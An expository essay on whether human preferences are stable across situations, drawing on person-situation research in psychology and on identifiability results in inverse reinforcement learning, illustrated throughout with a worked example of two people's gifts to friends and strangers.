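# Are human preferences stable enough across situations for values to be learned from them?

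## What would it mean for a preference to be stable?

A person's preferences are stable to the degree that their ranking of options stays the same over time and across situations. Economic models usually assume this stability. Psychologists have long argued over a related question, known as the person-situation debate, about whether character or circumstances do more to shape behaviour. Computer scientists rely on some form of stability whenever they train machines on human choices. Researchers in each field try to infer something lasting from behaviour that changes. This works only if something does last, which could be any of several different things.

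Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten dollars to spare. On Monday a friend near them is short of money, and on Tuesday a stranger is. Each time, Ana and Ben decide how much to give.

### The basic terms

*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, Ana prefers giving her friend eight dollars to giving her friend two. This ranking is Ana's own and doesn't establish whether either gift is good in itself. A preference also differs from a choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to the mind, but most economists have not followed him. The distinction matters here because an observer sees only the choice, and Ana may hand over two dollars because she left the rest of her money at home.

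Whether a preference counts as stable also depends on how an observer describes the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth or shelter. Similarly, giving eight dollars to a friend is a different option from giving eight dollars to a stranger, so someone can rank them differently without changing her mind.

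A value is broader. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, and "with family, friends or strangers", whereas attitudes and norms usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. Of Schwartz's ten basic values, benevolence (concern for the people one meets often) applies to Ana's friend, and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) applies to the stranger. An act usually involves several values, and in Schwartz's account each one's influence depends on how important it is to the person and how relevant it is to the act. Ana's priorities could therefore stay the same while the size of her gifts changes. Because the definition requires values to apply across situations,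 we need evidence to tell whether people actually hold goals that broad.

A trait is a lasting tendency that varies from person to person, such as generosity. A state is how a person acts, feels or judges at one moment, as when Ana, in a good mood on Monday afternoon, reaches for her purse. A situation is the circumstances of a choice, including who is present, what is on offer and how the question is put. The people involved can matter as much as the type of event. The psychologist Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, points out that a funeral for a co-worker's parent is very different from a funeral for one's own parent.

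### What a correlation measures

Most evidence on stability comes as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. Suppose a hundred people each make both gifts. The correlation is positive if those who give more to friends also tend to give more to strangers, and negative if they tend to give strangers less. If it is near zero, knowing the size of one gift does little to help predict the other, at least with a straight-line rule.

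Intermediate correlations are harder to picture. In the textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, Funder translates a correlation of .40 into a hit rate. Where guessing would be right half the time, a forecast would be right about 70 percent of the time. For comparison, the correlation between a weather station's elevation and its average daily temperature is −.34. A correlation shows how well we can sort people, for example into likely big and small givers, but not how much each person gives. If all hundred people gave strangers exactly four dollars less than they gave friends, the correlation would be a perfect +1, although every gift had changed.

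### Four claims that go by the name of stability

Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, attributes part of the long debate over consistency to people using the word in different senses without saying so. Four senses need to be distinguished.

In the narrowest sense, a preference is stable if a person makes the same choice every time the same situation returns. Ana meets the same friend in the same trouble and gives eight dollars again. This stability over time is enough for anyone who only needs to predict repeated choices, such as a shop that fills a standing order. It doesn't help predict what Ana will do when a stranger asks.

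A much stronger claim is that a person behaves at the same level in every situation, so that Ana gives eight dollars whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger. Krahe calls this absolute consistency and cites other psychologists who regard it as a straw man that even believers in traits reject. A learner would need absolute consistency to apply a figure from one setting to another without adjusting it, such as setting Ana's charity budget by what she gives her friends. Researchers have often tested it by checking whether a group's average stays the same, which shows little about individuals. If Ana went from eight dollars to two while Ben went from two to eight, the average would not change.

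Rank-order consistency means that people keep their positions relative to one another, even if their levels change. Funder observes that almost everybody talks more at a party than in line at the Department of Motor Vehicles, but whoever talks most at the party is likely to talk most in the line too. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, instead expects that the biggest talkers at a party are unlikely to be the biggest talkers at a seminar. Someone choosing among people needs to know their rank order, as a charity does when deciding whom to ask first, but knowing that Ana is more generous than Ben is of little use to a machine that has to act for Ana.

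Rank order can also mislead about individuals. Krahe imagines a group of four in which two people change sharply between situations and two hardly change. Suppose Carla gives eight dollars to a friend and three to a stranger, Dan gives six and one, Eva gives four to each, and Finn gives two to each. The correlation between gifts to friends and gifts to strangers is zero, even though Eva and Finn give the same amount in both cases and Carla and Dan each give the stranger five dollars less.

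The remaining claim is that a person's pattern of change stays the same. For example, Ana always gives friends about six dollars more than strangers. Krahe calls this coherence, and the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda call such a pattern a behavioural signature. An assistant that acts for one person in changing circumstances needs this kind of stability most. Identifying it also takes the most knowledge, because an observer must know how the person tends to react, how they see the situation, and how the two are linked. Anyone can find a pattern in a single pair of gifts after the fact, so the claim is meaningful only if the pattern returns on another occasion.

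### Dividing a gift into parts

These claims become easier to test once the behaviour is split into components:

behaviour = overall mean + person + situation + person-by-situation interaction + error

The person effect is how far someone's average lies from the overall mean. The situation effect is how far the average in a situation lies from the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of a particular gift after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. Lakey's formula for it is the person's score in that situation, minus the person's mean, minus the situation's mean, plus the overall mean.

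Suppose first that Ana gives eight dollars and four, and Ben six and two.

| | Friend | Stranger | Person's mean | Person effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 6 | +1 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Situation's mean | 7 | 3 | 5 | |
| Situation effect | +2 | −2 | | |

The interaction for Ana's gift to her friend is 8 − 6 − 7 + 5 = 0, and it is also zero for the other three gifts. Both people give four dollars less to a stranger than to a friend, but their rank order stays the same because Ana still gives two dollars more.

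Now let Ana give eight and two, and Ben four and six.

| | Friend | Stranger | Person's mean | Person effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Situation's mean | 6 | 4 | 5 | |
| Situation effect | +1 | −1 | | |

The person effects are now zero because Ana and Ben are equally generous on average. They differ only in how their generosity depends on the recipient. Ana's interaction is 8 − 5 − 6 + 5 = +2 with the friend and 2 − 5 − 4 + 5 = −2 with the stranger, and Ben's is −2 and +2.

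The gifts are equally spread out in both tables, because their squared distances from the overall mean add up to 20 in each. In the first table, the situation accounts for 16 of the 20, the person for 4 and the interaction for none. In the second, the interaction accounts for 16, the situation for 4 and the person for none.

The difference affects prediction. If we assume that everyone's gift falls by the same amount when the recipient is a stranger, we can try to predict Ben's gift to the stranger from the other three numbers. In the first table, Ana gives the stranger four less, so Ben's gift should fall from six to two, which it does. In the second, Ana gives six less, so Ben's gift should fall from four to minus two, but he actually gives six.

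Telling a real interaction from error requires repeating both situations. With only one gift in each cell, an apparent interaction could be an accident, such as Ben having had no small notes on Monday. Only a real interaction should produce the same pattern the second time.

A recent tutorial, *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, describes another way to do this analysis. The analyst picks one situation as a reference and measures how much each person changes from it in another. With the friend as reference, Ana and Ben both change by −4 in the first table, so the average change is −4 and the two people do not differ in how much they change. In the second table they change by −6 and +2, so the average of −2 describes neither of them. The choice of reference can affect the estimates, so the tutorial recommends a typical or neutral situation.

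Real data contain all of these parts. Lakey reports on 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons. The interaction accounted for 17 percent of the variation, persons for 8 percent and situations for 7 percent. When the "situations" were other people, rated on how supportive they seemed, the interaction accounted for 62 percent. These ratings are closer to the gift example, in which the situation is the recipient.

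A large interaction can arise even when everything inside each person is stable. According to Lakey, interactions occur partly because people weigh the same features differently. In two studies, participants judged descriptions of more than a hundred people, and researchers could work out how much traits such as agreeableness affected how supportive each participant thought those people were. The weights differed between participants. In the second table, if the stranger is in greater need than the friend, Ana's rule might be "two dollars, plus six for a friend" and Ben's "four dollars, plus two for urgent need". These two constant rules would produce every number in the table.

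### Learning values from varied choices

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, judgments or statements so that a machine can act on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two widely used methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each state or action) that would explain a person's observed behaviour, on the assumption that the person is roughly maximising it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use on large language models, people judge a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgments as a score, and developers train the system to earn high scores.

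Both methods have to allow for choices that don't match the person's preferences perfectly. The most common formula, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. If giving eight dollars is worth one unit of utility more to Ana than giving two, and β is 1, she gives eight about 73 percent of the time. At β = 0 she picks at random. Under this formula, a person's choices can vary even when their preferences are fixed.

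The formula goes wrong when the variation in someone's choices is not noise. Suppose Ana always gives eight dollars to friends and two to strangers, and meets both equally often. If the data don't record who was asking, they show only that she gives each amount half the time, and the formula will fit her as indifferent or random, although she is neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that these methods treat preferences as static and independent of context. The judgments used in training are often about something narrow, such as how well a response follows instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a model of those judgments to be a reasonable guide within that context and a poor one outside it. They accept reward learning for limited tasks like buying groceries, where people can usually say how they weigh quality against cost.

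One way a learner can handle variation is to average it out, on the view that passing influences push in both directions and cancel. This can work very well for traits. In Fleeson's studies, people's average behaviour in one week correlated at about .9 with their average in another. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) similarly proposes treating each preference as a distribution with a fairly stable mean and some systematic variation around it, due for example to economic crises or stress.

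But an average depends on the mix of situations behind it. In the second table, Ana and Ben both average five dollars. If three of every four people who ask are friends, Ana averages 6.50 and Ben 4.50. If three of every four are strangers, Ana averages 3.50 and Ben 5.50. More data with the same mix will only make the learner more confident in the result that mix produces.

Variation across situations can also help tell apart explanations that fit a single situation equally well. Ana's eight dollars to her friend could come from generosity to everyone, from special concern for friends, or from the hope of a favour in return. Seeing what she gives a stranger helps test the first explanation, and seeing what she gives when her friend can never trace the gift to her helps test the last. *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009) separated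 these motives in online experiments with real giving. People gave friends 52 percent more than they gave random strangers, and the prospect of future dealings added another 24 percent where giving was socially efficient. Some differences between givers also persisted across recipients. *What Do We Expect from Our Friends?* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009) found that how much people gave to an unnamed recipient predicted how generous they were to named ones.

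But the situations have to differ in a way that separates the possible explanations for a choice. In the second table, the friend is close and in little need, while the stranger is distant and in urgent need. Ana's two gifts therefore fit both the rule "two dollars, plus six for a friend" and the rule "eight dollars, minus six for urgent need". More gifts in the same two situations would not show which rule she follows, but a gift to a friend in urgent need would, since the first rule predicts eight dollars and the second predicts two.

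## When do choices in several environments reveal what a person wants?

Computer scientists who study inverse reinforcement learning have worked out in general when observations like Ana's gifts are enough to recover what someone wants. Their results cover situations where what a person does today affects the choices they face tomorrow.

The standard model starts with a list of states and a list of actions. A state is a condition of the world, not of anyone's mind, such as whether Ana and her friend are on good terms. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each period counts compared with the one before it. The reward function gives a number to each action in each state. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up the environment. A policy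 gives the probability that a person takes each action in each state, and an observer with enough data can estimate it by counting the person's choices.

A model of what a person does (a policy) is enough to copy them, but a model of what they want (a reward function) becomes useful when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour can't show directly how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Economists instead used choices made under the high tax to estimate what buyers wanted, and then computed what people with the same wants would do under other rates. The same problem arises in robotics. A program that had learned by imitation to make a simulated four-legged ant walk failed completely when researchers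 disabled two of the legs. Another program, which had learned a reward function that did not depend on the original body, found a new way to crawl.

### Why one environment is not enough

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the harmless reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward function from the harmful one. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in zero point and unit. A reward that is equal everywhere also fits anything a perfectly rational agent does, since every action is then equally good. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities representational, and no experiment can remove them.

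Ambiguity is harmful when two really different rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh imagine an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, is rewarding too, but less so. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent heads for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, y must be rewarding.

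Very different rewards can also produce the same behaviour because of how they are spread over time. Suppose we add a bonus for arriving in a state and take away an equivalent amount on leaving it. The bonuses and deductions cancel over time, so the agent behaves as before. But they cancel only for the transition probabilities we used to set them, so the two reward functions can predict different behaviour in a new environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from short lists of states and actions to very general ones, including continuous quantities. At best, observations in one environment identify everything about the reward except these bonuses and deductions and its values in circumstances that never come up.

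Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments. Learning in one yields a reward that works in both, while learning in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause mistakes.

### When the learner can choose the environments

Amin and Singh first consider how many environments are needed when the learner can build any environment it likes and the agent always acts optimally, with a reward that depends only on the state. The learner starts by finding the best and worst states. It pairs the states off and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. All the pairs fit into a single environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates for best and for worst. In each remaining state, the learner then lets the agent choose between staying there and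 taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If the agent takes the gamble, the next environment offers worse odds, and if it stays, better ones. Each choice halves the range in which that state's reward can lie.

The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error we accept. With 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it takes about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to measure all the others.

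Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study a learner that can only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze had an average error above 5 on the square it got most wrong.

The halving procedure relies on the reward staying the same across environments. If Ana wanted different things in different experiments, an early answer could rule out the range that contains her later reward, and the search would never go back to it. The procedure would still produce a number for every state, with no sign of the error.

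### An agent that doesn't always choose the best option

People are less predictable than Amin and Singh's agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that takes every action with some probability. It maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The larger λ is, the more random the behaviour. For such an agent, the value of an action is

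Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ × E[V(next state)]

where f is the reward function, E is the average over the possible next states, and V(s) is the value of being in state s, counting all future rewards. The agent then takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that utility now includes the future. Rawat and Rust point out that economists derive the same formula by assuming instead that the decision-maker always picks the best option but has passing tastes the observer can't see, so the choices only look random.

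Cao and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ × E[v(next state)] + v(s)

Their Theorem 1 states that we can put any function v into this equation, and the resulting reward will produce exactly the observed policy, with v as the agent's true value function. The observations therefore contain no information about v. This is because n states and k actions give nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. So n degrees of freedom remain.

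If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s). This reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it treats every choice as if the person cared only about the present. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption.

Now suppose we observe the same reward at work in two environments. The equation for f holds in each, so we can subtract one from the other, and f disappears:

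λ log π₁(a|s) − λ log π₂(a|s) = γ₁E₁[v₁(next state)] − v₁(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(next state)] + v₂(s)

We know everything on the left from observation. The unknowns on the right are the two value functions, and there is one linear equation for each pair of state and action. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if these equations leave no freedom in the value functions except for adding constants. By their Theorem 2, either the observations from such a pair determine the reward up to a constant, or no single reward function fits both environments.

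They also tested the result on a simulated problem with ten states and five actions. With one environment, the program reproduced the policy almost perfectly from six starting points but failed to find the true reward. When they also gave it the policy of an agent with the same reward and a much lower discount factor, it recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

### An example with two states

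Ana's gifts can show how this works. Suppose her friend needs money every week, and the friendship is either warm or cool. Each week Ana gives or keeps her money. In the traced setting the friend always learns who gave. A gift makes the friendship warm the next week, and keeping the money makes it cool. In the anonymous setting the friendship stays as it is, whatever Ana does. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. We observe how often she gives:

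| | Friendship warm | Friendship cool |
|---|---|---|
| Traced | 80% | 50% |
| Anonymous | 50% | 20% |

If we had only the traced setting, many rewards would fit. Here are two of them:

| | Give, warm | Keep, warm | Give, cool | Keep, cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reward | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Friendship reward | 1.16 | 1.16 | −2.08 | −0.69 |

The giving reward comes from setting v to 0 in both states. Under it, Ana enjoys giving to a warm friend and does not care what happens to the friendship. The friendship reward comes from setting v to 2.77 when the friendship is warm and 0 when it is cool. Under it, she gets no pleasure from giving in itself and dislikes giving to a cool friend, but she very much wants the friendship to be warm.

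Both rewards imply that she gives to a warm friend 80 percent of the time in the traced setting. Under the giving reward, giving is better than keeping by 1.39, which makes the odds of giving four to one. Under the friendship reward, giving and keeping are equally good today, but giving leads to a state whose value is 2.77 higher, and half of that is again 1.39.

The anonymous setting distinguishes the two rewards because a gift there can't affect the friendship, so only the immediate rewards matter. The giving reward again predicts 80 and 50 percent, while the friendship reward predicts the 50 and 20 percent that we observe. We can also work out the friendship reward from the choices, without guessing it in advance. Anonymity lowers the log odds of giving by 1.39 in both states. This drop equals γ times the difference in value between a warm and a cool friendship, so that difference is 2.77.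 Theorem 1 then gives the rest up to a constant.

The example also lets us test whether one reward function operates in both settings. A traced gift has the same effect on next week's friendship whether the friendship is warm or cool now. If the reward function is the same in both settings, anonymity must therefore lower the log odds of giving by the same amount in warm and cool friendships.

Now suppose that Ana's reward changes. She dislikes giving to a cool friend because the friend sees her make the first move, and anonymity removes that embarrassment. In the anonymous setting she gives 50 percent of the time, whether the friendship is warm or cool. Her log odds of giving fall by 1.39 when the friendship is warm and stay the same when it is cool, so no single reward function can explain her choices. The learner can tell that something changed, but can't tell what it was.

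Other changes pass the test. Suppose the giving reward is Ana's real reward in the traced setting, because she likes her friend to see her give. Anonymity lowers her reward for giving by 1.39 in both states. She then gives 80 and 50 percent of the time in the traced setting and 50 and 20 percent in the anonymous one, the same numbers as in the first table. A learner that assumes a common reward will infer that she cares a great deal about the friendship, although she doesn't care about it at all.

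A new setting could expose this mistake, such as one where the friend still learns who gave but finds charity humiliating, so that a gift makes the friendship cool and keeping the money makes it warm. Under the friendship reward, Ana would give 26 percent of the time when the friendship is warm and 8 percent when it is cool. If she just likes her friend to see her give, she would still give 80 percent of the time when it is warm and 50 percent when it is cool.

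### How many conditions the data must meet

Ana's choices had to meet only one condition. The number of conditions in other problems follows from a result by Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the equations for two environments as a matrix with a row for each combination of state and action and a column for each of the 2|S| unknown values, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1. The required rank is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

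There are |S||A| equations in all, and finding the values uses up 2|S| − 1 of them. The rest are conditions that the data must satisfy if there is a common reward:

|S||A| − (2|S| − 1) = |S|(|A| − 2) + 1

We can check this by counting the data. Two policies give 2|S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, and a common reward has |S||A| − 1 free parameters, ignoring the constant. The difference is again |S|(|A| − 2) + 1.

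With ten states and five actions, as in the simulation by Cao and colleagues, the data must meet 31 conditions to be consistent with a common reward. With two actions, the data must meet only one, however many states there are. Yes-or-no choices therefore provide almost no test of whether a common reward exists, though they may identify it exactly if it does.

Giving Ana a third option would make the test much stronger. Suppose she can also make a small gift, which in the traced setting makes the friendship warm half the time. The formula now gives three conditions. If the friendship reward is correct, anonymity should lower the log odds of a large gift, compared with keeping the money, by 1.39 in both states, and those of a small gift by half as much. If Ana just likes her friend to see her give a gift of any size, the drop is 1.39 for both gifts, and the test detects that the friendship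 reward is wrong. Adding environments also helps, since two actions and three suitably different environments give |S| + 1 conditions, or three in Ana's case.

Real frequencies never satisfy such conditions exactly, so a learner must decide whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can have large effects if the equations are close to redundant, which happens when the environments are nearly alike. Suppose that, instead of making gifts anonymous, we arranged for the friend to overlook one gift in ten and treat it as no gift. Under the friendship reward, Ana's giving would then fall only from 80 to 77 percent and from 50 to 46 percent. Measuring these drops reliably would take thousands of observed choices.

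### What even many environments cannot show

Environments that differ at random usually differ enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. But they prove that some rewards can't be identified from any number of environments whenever the state includes something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather or the stock market.

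Ana's case shows why. Suppose chance decides whether a friend or a stranger asks her for money. If we added ten points to her reward on every day a friend asks, whether or not she gives, she would behave exactly as before because she can't influence who asks. Her choices can show how much she wants to give to each, but not whether she would rather meet friends than strangers. This preference doesn't matter for predicting her gifts, but it would matter to an assistant that could arrange whom she meets.

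Behaviour in a new environment can be predicted without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if observing the person there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a simulated grid with changing winds, they could not recover the reward, but data from agents in four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other. They also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons outside its control. The matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the data still predicted the firm's behaviour in a much more volatile environment. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

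*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, which chooses among the available environments. The learner first goes through all of them in turn, then repeatedly picks the one from which it can still learn the most about the reward. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals the agent couldn't reach. The agent wandered aimlessly in these mazes, which showed that all the squares within reach were equally rewarding.

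Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly the learned reward can perform in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, but the other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. For example, someone who has watched Ana only when she had plenty of money can't expect to learn what she would do when she is poor by collecting more of the same data.

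### One reward function for every environment

All these results assume that the same reward function operates in every environment. Ana may still give friends eight dollars and strangers two, because a reward function can assign different numbers to different states, and who is asking can be part of the state. Only the rule that connects circumstances to rewards has to stay the same. Of the four senses of stability, the theorems require something like coherence, but not absolute consistency.

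But this flexibility makes rewards harder to learn. If friends and strangers are different states and no assumption links them, the learner must estimate separate rewards for each, and Ana's gifts to friends don't show how much she wants to give to strangers. A learner can connect the two by assuming that the reward depends on a few features, such as closeness and need, as Rolland and colleagues did for the firm. The learner also needs data on every circumstance that matters, such as Ana's mood or the wording of the request. Without those data, a constant rule will seem to change between environments.

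If every environment has its own reward function, two environments involve 2|S||A| unknown rewards but supply only 2|S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, so 2|S| values remain free. The learner can't use observations in the anonymous setting to infer Ana's reward in the traced one. Any two policies are compatible with the model, so no behaviour could count against it. The learner also can't predict what Ana will do in a new environment, because nobody has observed her reward function there.

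*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the theorem for a reward that may differ at every step. For any sequence of policies and any choice of value functions, there is again a reward that fits. By contrast, Cao and colleagues prove that even a single environment can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the task has a fixed end with a known final reward, and the agent's actions can lead to a wide enough variety of states. The future counts for less and less as the end approaches, and this variation provides the information that a second environment otherwise would.

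A failed test doesn't prove that a person's wants have changed, because the model makes other assumptions that could be wrong. The method requires knowing the discount factor, the amount of randomness and what the person believes about the consequences of each action. Rawat and Rust note that economists often make the strong assumption that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Suppose Ana wrongly thinks that her friend will find out about anonymous gifts. She gives 80 and 50 percent of the time in both settings, and a learner built on the assumption that her beliefs are correct will wrongly infer the giving reward, even though the data pass the test. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow their idealised model, and behaviour alone can't in general separate a mistake from an unusual preference.

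In some models, most of the reward stays the same across environments and the rest changes with the situation. These models fall between those with one reward for all environments and those with a separate reward for each. How much they can learn depends on how large and regular the changes are in real people.

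## How consistent is behaviour from one situation to the next?

For about a century, psychologists have measured how much behaviour changes between situations. Most have studied rank order, which is whether the most honest or talkative people in one situation are also the most honest or talkative in another.

### Early studies of children

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May led a project that gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without getting caught, such as by letting them mark their own tests. *Studies in the nature of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928) compared how the children behaved on the different tests of honesty. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was only about .23. It would have been higher if honesty were a single trait that worked the same way everywhere, because a child who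 copied answers in class would then also be likely to pocket stray coins.

According to *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004), psychologists assumed that traits correspond directly to behaviour, so a more conscientious person should act more conscientiously than other people in many kinds of situations. In a study published in 1929, Theodore Newcomb tested this assumption for extraversion at a summer camp. He kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations, including how much of the time each boy talked at table and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about .14, and the most common value was around zero.

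A correlation of .14 is barely noticeable in everyday life. If we pick two boys at random, the one who is more outgoing in one situation will be more outgoing in another only about 54 percent of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Mischel writes that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to move into social psychology.

### What Mischel did and did not conclude

Walter Mischel reviewed decades of similar findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaire scores for a trait and behaviour they measured in some other way (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Richard Nisbett later raised the upper figure to .40.

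People still disagree about what Mischel concluded. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* summarises his view of personality's importance as "not much", and many psychologists at the time read the book as an attack on their field. Mischel describes his argument as narrower. He thought researchers had looked for stability in the wrong place by expecting people to keep their rank order across very different situations. He accepts that people differ reliably on average, so that some are more sociable or punctual than others. In 1968 he also granted that people are probably consistent in their intellectual abilities and styles of thinking, as Diener and Larsen (1984) point out in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*.

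Some philosophers have used the same evidence to question whether most people have virtues such as honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, Gilbert Harman and John Doris doubt only that most people have traits that work consistently across all the relevant situations. They accept that many people have stable "local" traits, which apply only in narrow situations such as eating at home.

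Mischel also explains why we should expect low correlations. Situations that mean different things to a person prompt different goals and expectations, so a sensible person will act differently in them. People can then change places in the ranking while each follows a constant rule, like Ana and Ben. Low correlations are therefore not direct evidence that preferences are unstable.

### Are situations any more powerful?

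Some psychologists went further than Mischel and argued that if traits explain so little, situations must explain most of what people do. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested this by converting the results of classic social psychology experiments into correlations, which put them on the same scale as the results for traits.

Some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations found effects about as large as the supposed upper limit for traits. In one experiment, people who were in more of a hurry were less likely to help someone in distress, with a correlation of −.39. In another, the correlation between the number of bystanders and helping was −.38. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, which measured whether people would obey an order to give someone what they believed were electric shocks, obedience had a correlation of .42 with the victim's isolation and .36 with the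 authority figure's closeness. A later review of the field put the typical effect of a situation at only .21.

This comparison weakens the argument that situations must be important because traits are not. But behaviour still isn't easy to predict from either one, because a correlation of .40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in behaviour (.40 squared).

The .40 also measures something different from Newcomb's .14. It is the correlation between a trait score and behaviour, whereas Newcomb's is between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. People filling in a questionnaire can draw on their memories of many situations, so their answers should predict behaviour better than a single act does.

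### How far averaging can help

In another reply to Mischel, Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers should average over many observations so that passing influences cancel out. He showed that, for several kinds of behaviour and feeling, averages become more reliable as they cover more occasions.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, shows how much averaging helps. To derive it, we rescale the scores in each situation so that their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, and assume that the scores in any two situations correlate at r. We then add up each person's scores in k situations. The variance of these totals is

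k + k(k − 1)r

because each of the k scores contributes its own variance of 1, and each score also contributes r for each of the k − 1 others.

Now we add up the same people's scores in another k situations. Each of the k scores in one total correlates at r with each of the k scores in the other, so the covariance between the totals is k²r. To get the correlation, we divide this by the variance, which is the same for both totals:

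k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averages have the same correlation as totals, since we only divide every total by k.

For Newcomb's boys, r is .14 and k is 21, so the formula gives 2.94 / 3.80, or about .77. If the boys had gone through another 21 situations of the same sort, their averages across the two sets should have correlated at about .77, even though any two situations correlated at only .14.

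Predicting what a boy will do in one new situation is much harder. The covariance between his total and his new score is kr. Dividing by the standard deviation of the totals, which is the square root of their variance, gives

correlation with one new situation = √(r × kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

For Newcomb's boys this is the square root of .14 × .77, or about .33. As we add more situations, the fraction approaches 1, so the correlation rises toward a limit of √r, which is .37.

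| Situations in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .14 | .14 |
| 5 | .45 | .25 |
| 21 | .77 | .33 |
| 100 | .94 | .36 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .37 |

The limit exists because averaging evens out one-off influences in our estimate of a boy's usual behaviour, but such influences still affect what he does in the single situation we want to predict. He may have a headache that day, or the situation may affect him in an unusual way. Even if we knew every boy's long-run average exactly, we could account for only 14 percent of the differences between boys in a single situation.

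We can also use these results to compare two boys picked at random. If the scores follow a bell curve, the boy with the higher average over 21 situations will also have the higher average over the next 21 about 78 percent of the time. But he will score higher in any one new situation only about 61 percent of the time.

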